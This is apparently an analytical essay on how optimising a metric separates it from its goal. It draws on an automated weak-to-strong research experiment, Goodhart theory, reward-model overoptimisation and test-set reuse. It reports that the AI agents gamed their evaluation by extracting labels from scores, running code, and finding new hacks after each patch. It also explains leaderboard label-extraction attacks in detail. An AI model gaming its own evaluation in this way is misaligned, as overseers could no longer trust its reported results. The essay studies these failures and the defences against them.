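Finally, in the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Outside this experiment, that is an excellent way to check a program, and the labels it gives are mostly right. But the experimenters meant the task to represent work that a supervisor cannot check. Running the code therefore makes the score useless as a measure of weak-to-strong supervision, even though the gain in the student's accuracy is real.

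None of the authors had predicted any of these hacks. They patched the environment, and the agents found new ones.

Limiting the number of submissions helped little. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the hacks only when it was about as low as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back. A cap tight enough to work also removes most of the feedback needed for hill-climbing, because the agent learns about both its method and the test set from the same score.

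Anthropic states that the hacks do not invalidate the results, because the researchers detected and disqualified those entries. This is reasonable for the blatant cases, but disqualifying them does not remove the milder effect of choosing among ideas by their test scores, which was how the whole search worked. Wen and colleagues concede that, with unlimited submissions, the test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods and so cannot also use for an unbiased final result. The number of disqualified entries also does not show how many hacks the researchers missed.

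### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

To see whether the gains were specific to the chat data, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic gives these results:

| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Runner-up on chat | 0.75 | Negative |

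The best method did very well on maths, and even its coding score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

These results are good evidence that the best method did not rely only on quirks of the chat test, because a student selected for its lucky seed, or a handful of extracted labels, would not help on maths. The ban on changing the methods also gives some protection against the known shortcuts in maths and coding, which required purpose-built steps such as counting answers or running programs.

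The out-of-distribution tests gave much less protection. On maths and coding, Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting patterns in the datasets also scored well on the out-of-distribution questions. Machine-learning researchers often use such tests to catch shortcuts, assuming that a shortcut will stop working when the data changes. Here, mostly the source or difficulty of the problems changed. The most common answer can still be right on a harder maths problem, and an agent that can run a program on an easy problem can usually do so on a hard one. To catch a shortcut, a test has to change whatever the shortcut depends on, which is difficult when nobody has thought of the shortcut.

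The researchers ran their last test at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat responses are. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This is a gain in the evaluation score, not a PGR, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.78 or 0.97.

The two accounts of the Sonnet 4 trial differ over which method the researchers used. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method" in its announcement, and press coverage repeated this. Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as the noisy-channel method, which had scored 0.78 on chat, so it was not the best. The technical report is more reliable because it is more specific and explains how the method failed. If the report is right, the trial provides no evidence about the method that reached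 0.97.

It also helps explain the failure. The noisy-channel method can correct a label only if the strong model already clearly favours one label. On Anthropic's production data, the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, so $\pi$ in the formula above stayed too close to 0.5. The runner-up had failed on coding for a very similar reason.

### Two readings of the results

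Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems where a program can grade the outcome. They think the main difficulty is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise against without overfitting. They suggest giving agents several domains and datasets during the search, then testing the resulting methods on new ones.

Anthropic also suggests that, if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across domains, researchers could use them to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as the planning of research projects. This argument depends on the methods generalising widely, so the negative result on coding is more relevant to it than the record score on chat.

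Wen and colleagues suspect an elicitation failure, meaning that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, and do not think the result reveals a fundamental limit. They asked the model only for a single-token choice between A and B. It might have expressed clearer preferences if it had reasoned before answering, or if they had compared the probabilities it gave to longer continuations.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* is more sceptical. It emphasises that the results "vanished in production" and that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. On this view, the search mostly found ways to exploit two small models and one dataset. The researchers partly agree, writing that the agents' ideas tend to depend on structure specific to the data and models used to discover them, and that a method transfers only if the same structure is present again.

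Bowkis and colleagues use the experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people still write the metrics. They expect agents eventually to propose metrics too, and warn that a hidden flaw in such a metric would carry over into all research that optimises against it.

The transfer to maths is hard to reconcile with the strongest sceptical view, that the agents' gains came only from noise and cheating on the chat test. The coding results are equally hard to reconcile with the view that a high PGR on one dataset identifies a generally good method, since the runner-up had a high score and did harm elsewhere. With only two methods and two new datasets, it is unclear how often a method found this way will transfer.

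None of the experiments tested whether PGR tracks people's ability to supervise more capable systems. They all used questions with known answers, and the transfer tests on maths and coding measured PGR again.

The Sonnet 4 trial may have failed because the method depends on something peculiar to the Qwen models and the original chat data, or because the researchers asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences in the wrong way. Either problem would produce weak preferences and a negligible gain, so the trial cannot show which explanation is right. Repeating it with richer ways of asking would help. Clearer preferences and higher accuracy would support the second explanation, while clearer preferences without higher accuracy would point to a problem with the method. Trying the best method on Sonnet 4 would instead test whether the agents' highest score had any value at production scale.

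## Why selecting on a metric separates it from the goal

A search can separate a metric from its goal even when nobody cheats. It keeps whatever scores well, and a candidate may score well because it is good or for some unrelated reason. Trying more candidates creates more chances for one to win for an unrelated reason. The harm depends largely on the kind of error in the metric.

### Four kinds of failure

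*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure affects every inexact metric, because selecting for a high score selects for error as well as quality. For example, a laboratory that compares many training methods on a few hundred test questions will tend to choose a good method that also happened to suit those questions.

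In extremal failure, the search reaches a region where the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. For example, among the changes people ordinarily try, those that speed up the training of a small network may usually speed up a large one too. But a search through thousands of changes could settle on extreme settings that suit only the small network. This can happen because the relationship was an approximation that fitted only ordinary cases, or because the system behaves differently past some boundary.

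Causal failure happens when somebody raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks does this, as would a researcher who raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by training the ceiling model badly.

Adversarial failure requires another party that has its own aims and reacts to the metric. One example is the financial institutions that moved business into assets outside a monetary target. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Wen and colleagues' agents similarly raised their coding scores by running the programs.

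That case could count as causal or adversarial, depending on whether an automated researcher is seen as the laboratory's tool or as a separate party. The distinction affects the remedy, because better design can permanently fix a causal mistake, whereas an adversary adapts to the repair. These agents did find new hacks after each patch.

### The best of 150 candidates

Regressional failure is the easiest kind to calculate. Let each candidate method have a true value $G$ and a score $M = G + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of $G$ and has mean zero. $G$ and $E$ are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, and $G$ has mean $\mu$. We want the expected true value of a candidate whose score is $m$.

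1. Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance of $G$ and $M$ is $\sigma_G^2$ and the variance of $M$ is $\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2$.
2. Choose a number $\lambda$ that makes $G - \lambda M$ uncorrelated with $M$. This requires $\sigma_G^2 - \lambda(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2) = 0$.
3. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are also independent. Learning the score therefore leaves the expected value of $G - \lambda M$ at $\mu - \lambda\mu$.
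4. Adding $\lambda m$ back gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mu + \lambda\,(m - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

On average, only the fraction $\lambda$ of a candidate's lead is real.

Chen and colleagues scored around 150 methods, so 150 is a realistic number of candidates. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. If the true values and the errors have equal variances, $\lambda$ is one half, and half of the winner's lead over the mean is error.

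Suppose true PGR averages 0.30 across candidates with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 0.10. The top candidate will score about 0.67 on average, but its true PGR will average about 0.49. Choosing that candidate is still the right decision even though its score is too high, because in this model a higher score always means a higher expected true PGR. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this looks like the easiest kind of failure to correct, since Bayes' rule can be used to adjust the score.

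However, the correction needs the variances of both the true values and the errors, and these can change during a search. Candidates differ a lot in quality early on, but late in a hill-climb many are small variations on the same method, so their true values are close together while the noise is as large as before. With standard deviations of 0.02 for true values and 0.06 for errors, only a tenth of the winner's lead is real. If an agent reruns one method with many random seeds and reports the best run, none of that run's lead is real.

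### When the error has heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but some other kinds of error are usually small and occasionally enormous. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such errors can cancel the whole benefit of selection. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and that its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. They then keep only candidates that score above a threshold $t$ and raise the threshold:

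$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[G \mid G + E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[G]$$

In the limit, the selected candidates are no better than average. When a sum is huge and one of its parts is heavy-tailed, that part almost always accounts for the size, so a huge score carries hardly any information about quality. If the error has very light tails and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of $G$ instead grows without bound.

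In research, this might happen through a fault in the scoring program. Suppose that one candidate in 200 triggers the fault, regardless of its quality. The fault adds a bonus that varies widely but is always much larger than the differences in quality between candidates. Apart from this bonus, the scores measure quality exactly. If any candidate triggers the fault, the one with the largest bonus wins, and its expected quality is average.

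| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one fault | Winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.46 |
| 50 | 22% | 1.75 |
| 150 | 53% | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

Searching helps at first and then does harm, although the metric is the same throughout and nobody has tried to exploit the fault.

Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on language models trained to maximise a reward model's score. Developers often limit this training with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original's. The penalty does not reliably help when the rewards are heavy-tailed. A model can then push its average reward arbitrarily high with almost no divergence, by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing an output with an enormous score.

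Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. The larger model's rewards for chatbot-generated text were approximately normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring text found only outputs so improbable that producing them even 1% of the time would incur a large penalty for almost no extra reward. However, the theory's reassuring result for light tails assumes that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

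An accuracy score cannot exceed 100%, and a bounded reward rules out the strict form of this failure. But an agent that obtains the test answers can raise its score more in one step than honest methods can in hundreds of experiments, so the effect is much the same over the range of scores that matters.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach without assuming independence.

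### Why a completely safe proxy is so rare

Perhaps a designer could avoid the problem by choosing a proxy that never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea an exact definition. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by the expected reward that each one earns. A proxy and a goal are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

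$$J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the goal.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because ignoring one room is never enough to reverse a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

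The safe proxy becomes unsafe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half of the time and does nothing else, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but lower on the goal (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every randomised policy is available, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the goal does or give them all the same value. The argument is simplest for a system that can toss a weighted coin before it starts:

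1. Suppose that the pair is unhackable and that neither reward is constant. Then one policy is best on both rewards, and another is worst on both.
2. Mix the two, choosing the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise steadily from minimum to maximum.
3. Any other policy earns the same goal reward as the mixture at some $\lambda = a$, and the same proxy reward as the mixture at some $\lambda = b$.
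4. If $a$ and $b$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable after all. Therefore $a = b$ for every policy, and the two rankings are identical.

The result holds even among policies that already do well on the proxy. But if the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A fixed list of finished training methods is such a set. However, the theorem does not identify which metric is safe, and an agent that writes new code keeps adding to the list.

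The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever find it, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally. It covers only proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy does worse on the goal than that policy. This is closer to what a laboratory needs to know, which is whether the winning method is worse than the one it already had.

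### Metrics that leave something out

Many metrics accurately measure some of what people want but omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes, of which the proxy metric includes only some. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another.

They prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute a little to increase one the proxy includes, so the state could not be final.

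One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The value to the designers is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that those two start at 1, the two omitted attributes start at 7, and none can fall below 0.

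| Stage | Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising a proxy that omits some valued attributes helps at first, because the system had neglected the attributes the proxy measures. Total value then falls below its starting level while the proxy keeps rising. Under further conditions on resources and preferences, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

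Research scores also leave things out. PGR, for example, does not include how much compute was used or how much of a student's improvement came from the teacher's labels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the proxy as the balance of attributes changes, but somebody has to notice what is being lost.

### Overoptimisation curves from 2022

These theories show that performance on the goal can rise and then fall, but not how often or how quickly this happens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

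They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring responses. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

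so choosing the best of 150 responses corresponds to a $d$ of about 2. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

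They attribute the gap between the proxy's rise and $\alpha$ to regressional failure. Independent noise of the kind in the 150-candidate example cannot make the gold score fall, so they attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal failure, in which responses move away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial failure because their models were not capable enough for it, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

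The experiments also support updating the proxy. If developers retrain it $k$ times during reinforcement learning, the formula predicts an extra gold score of $\beta d \ln k$, under simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test. Retraining does not remove the regressional part.

### Do more capable optimisers do more harm?

Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with better responses and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so greater capability did not lead to more overoptimisation in this experiment.

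In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, and in an Atari game. They varied the agents' size, training time, precision of action and quality of observation. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward, which represents the intended goal, fell as the agents became more capable.

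Pan and colleagues studied a traffic simulation in which the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller models learned to let cars merge smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the drivers on the slip road were stuck. The researchers found abrupt shifts like this one with four of the proxies. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward had been strongly correlated.

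Greater capability did not always do harm. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded agents for keeping an aircraft alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the goal was the ordinary game score. Larger models steered better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, though some agents exploited a bug that kept the aircraft still.

Extra capability made different things possible in the two studies. Gao and colleagues started with language models that already wrote reasonable answers, then optimised them a measured distance from that starting point. Pan and colleagues' agents learned their behaviour from the proxy, so a larger model could discover a strategy that a smaller one could not carry out. Automated researchers are more like Pan and colleagues' agents, because they look for new strategies and a more capable agent can find more of them. But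 the evidence is limited, since Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model and Pan and colleagues studied simple simulated worlds.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model, and so have no explicit score to exploit. Performance still rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data support a curve with a peak more strongly than they support that particular formula. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as answer length, which is another reason not to assume that harm always increases with capability.

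Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model optimisation as choosing among normally distributed options on the basis of $M$ pairwise comparisons, and they prove that the expected true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

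$K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ is the share of options relevant to a given request. The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ options. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so the optimiser can do no better than pick the best of the compared options.

For the best of 150, $K$ is about 4.02 and the first limit is $2.83\sigma$. Perfect selection achieves $2.65\sigma$ on average, so this limit is fairly tight even for a small search.

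Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, though $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Under either formula, extra data has sharply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

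This revises the 2022 account. The amount of optimisation a proxy can support grows only with the logarithm of the information about the goal that went into it. Searching for longer cannot make up for missing information. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with full training of a language model.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar model of selection and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, an agent that optimises an objective defined over a large space of outcomes will, with high probability, perform catastrophically.

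### More search or better research

A best score may also rise only because the system made more attempts, not because its design improved. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, points out that the same agents with the same tools will score higher if they keep the best of several runs instead of reporting a single one.

The formula for independent normal errors can separate these effects. The examples below use a standard deviation of 0.10 for true values, as before.

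| Average true value | Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Testing 150 candidates instead of 10 raises the winner's score by about 0.16 and its true value by half as much, so extra search finds better methods but the score exaggerates the improvement. A team that proposes better methods and tests only 10 of them also reaches a score of 0.67, and its winner has a higher true value. The noisier test gives the highest score of all, but its winner's true value is barely higher than that of the best of 10 under the quieter test. A careless evaluation can therefore make a small improvement look like a large one.

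To compare two research systems fairly, an experimenter has to report how many candidates each one scored and how noisy the scores were. Akhbari uses the term "overfitting tax" for the loss that comes from choosing among many runs with an imperfect proxy. In an evolutionary search, this tax depends on the total number of runs scored, so spreading the same number of runs over more generations need not reduce it.

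The table is only a guide to a real hill-climb, where candidates are not independent because each one builds on earlier winners, and where repeated scoring leaks information about the test. Measuring the winner again on fresh data removes the luck that this model describes, but not any error that both measurements share.

### Where the turning point lies

A laboratory cannot work out from this theory when to stop optimising a new metric. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary from one proxy to another. Both peaks are also very sensitive to $\alpha/\beta$. Raising it from 4 to 5 moves the best-of-$n$ peak from about 150 candidates to about 1,400.

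Behaviour before the peak may give little warning of the decline. In the example of the faulty scoring program, the winner's expected quality peaks at around 40 candidates if the fault affects one in 200, and at more than 200 if it affects one in 2,000. Somebody who checked 40 candidates would most likely find no fault in either case. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it involves a sharp change as the system scales up. The traffic agents in Pan and colleagues' study also changed abruptly.

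Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could locate their peaks because they had a gold model at every level of optimisation. The score being optimised was a poor substitute because it kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, and Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that predicted the optimised score well. Estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for PGR would similarly require direct measurements of how well people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, across methods with a range of scores, and nobody has such measurements.

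## How repeated scoring uses up a test set

A laboratory that cannot measure its goal directly depends on its test set, but each score makes the next one a little less reliable. Scores are calculated using the correct answers, so each one reveals some information about those answers. An agent that uses past scores to choose its next method gradually builds this information into its methods, so the test set becomes training data.

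### How much one score gives away

Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions. Changing one prediction raises accuracy by half a percentage point if the new answer is right and lowers it by the same amount if it is wrong, so comparing the exact scores before and after reveals the label. If the ceiling model scores 20 points above the teacher, the same change moves performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.025, enough to show in a score with two decimals. The agents in Wen et al. extracted five labels this way.

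An agent could work out all 200 binary labels with 200 submissions. It would submit a baseline set of answers, then change one answer at a time in the next 199 submissions. Each change in score would reveal one label, and the baseline score would then give the last. Changing several answers at once can reduce the number of submissions. An exact score has 201 possible values, so it carries at most about 7.65 bits of information. The labels hold up to 200 bits, so recovering them all with certainty takes at least 27 submissions.

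The agent doesn't have to target particular labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions that needs only random guesses:

1. Submit many random sets of answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the sets kept.

Each set kept was slightly lucky on these questions, and the vote adds up the luck. On the 200-question test, a vote built from 100 random submissions scores about 65%, and one built from 400 scores about 78%. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling model 80%, these votes have PGRs of about 0.25 and 0.9. Guesses on fresh questions would score 50%, a PGR of −0.5. An honest search that combines features of its earlier winners also accumulates luck, but to a lesser degree.

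### Rounding, noise and combined scores

A server can make its feedback coarser by rounding PGR to the nearest 0.1. This hides most changes to a single answer, because it takes four such changes to move the score by a full step. But an agent can keep changing answers until the rounded score moves, and near that boundary a single change is visible again. Rounding helps even less against the voting attack, which Blum and Hardt prove still works when the rounding step is as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ questions. For 200 questions, that step is 7 points of accuracy, or 0.35 in PGR. Coarser rounding than this would hide most of the differences between good and bad methods.

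Random noise has a similar drawback. Suppose the server adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each PGR, and the agent already knows its baseline. The agent then identifies a label correctly 69% of the time from one changed submission, and 98% of the time by averaging 16 repeats. An honest researcher would also need repeats to confirm an improvement of 0.05.

The server can also combine several datasets into one score. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, one changed answer moves PGR by only 0.0025, so rounding to the nearest 0.01 usually hides the change and still leaves a useful score. However, the agent no longer learns which dataset a method helped on, so it has less information when a method fails.

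Some of the lost detail was of little use anyway. An accuracy of 75% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, or 0.15 in PGR, so the second decimal of a single PGR mostly reflects which questions happened to be in the test. Comparisons between two methods on the same questions are more precise, because the same hard questions affect both.

### The reusable holdout

If researchers fix all their methods before seeing any scores, a standard formula covers the risk of testing many of them. For $k$ methods and $n$ questions, the chance that any measured accuracy is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

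$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 methods, the chance that any method's score is off by more than three points is less than one in 30,000. The formula no longer applies once earlier scores influence which method is tried next, because that method then depends on the questions that will test it. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how easily an ordinary analysis goes wrong. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout (test) examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated. It scored over 63% on the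 holdout set, although no classifier can truly beat 50% on random labels.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each method that the analyst submits:

1. The program calculates the method's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
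3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. With the noise added, an analyst learns almost nothing about any single test example and so cannot fit a method to it.

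Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ submissions is within $\tau$ of the true value, provided that fewer than $B$ of the methods have substantially overfitted the training set. The number of holdout examples this takes is of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

Because $m$ appears only inside logarithms, the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. Only overfitted methods use up the set.

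The constants in the proof are so large that keeping 150 answers within five points of the truth, with 95% probability and a budget of ten, requires about 58 million examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use. With looser settings, 10,000 examples were enough to prevent the false 63%, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried a real signal.

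Thresholdout cannot be used unchanged in a PGR search, because the agents have no correct labels and so cannot compute a training score. But Dwork and colleagues point out that any other estimate can replace that score. An agent could predict its result before each submission and use up budget only when the prediction was badly wrong.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt require an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all a competition needs. If a submission's error rate beats the previous best by more than a margin $\eta$, their server, the Ladder, releases the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old one, which gives no information about how far the submission fell short.

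An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so even a very long run contains few informative replies. This limits the number of different paths the search could have taken, and the formula for fixed methods can then cover all of them at once. With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error after $k$ submissions is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

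An ordinary leaderboard's error under the voting attack grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. No scoring rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a photo-quality competition on the contest platform Kaggle. The rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, so honest competitors would have lost little.

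The required improvement is larger on a small test. If two methods disagree on a fifth of 200 questions, the margin is about 3.2 points, and PGR must rise by 0.16 before the server reports any gain. With 5,000 questions, a rise of about 0.03 is enough.

The Ladder's protection is also weaker when the test set is small. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a contest with 120 samples, split about equally between training, leaderboard and final test, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. They attacked the leaderboard by building a model one feature at a time, always adding the feature that had caused the Ladder's last reported improvement. After ten rounds, the model's squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, although a useless model should score about 1. They suggest releasing a randomised estimate instead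 of the score.

Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share their findings should therefore share one Ladder, so that it reports a gain only when a submission beats the whole team's best score.

### Why human competitors overfit so little

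These attacks show what can happen, but human researchers have reused test sets for years with little apparent harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by collecting new images from the original sources and following the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

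Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them against the old tests for longest. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

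Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits one test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part, and the private part decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions they traced had very small test sets or non-random splits, and in one competition the test data came from only seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review, also finds that public and private scores generally move together.

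There are several explanations for this result, and they apply unequally to automated researchers:

- **People use the scores sparingly.** Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst who checks only whether a new submission is well above the last best one is, in effect, following the Ladder. Agents that submit many random seeds or change single answers are not.
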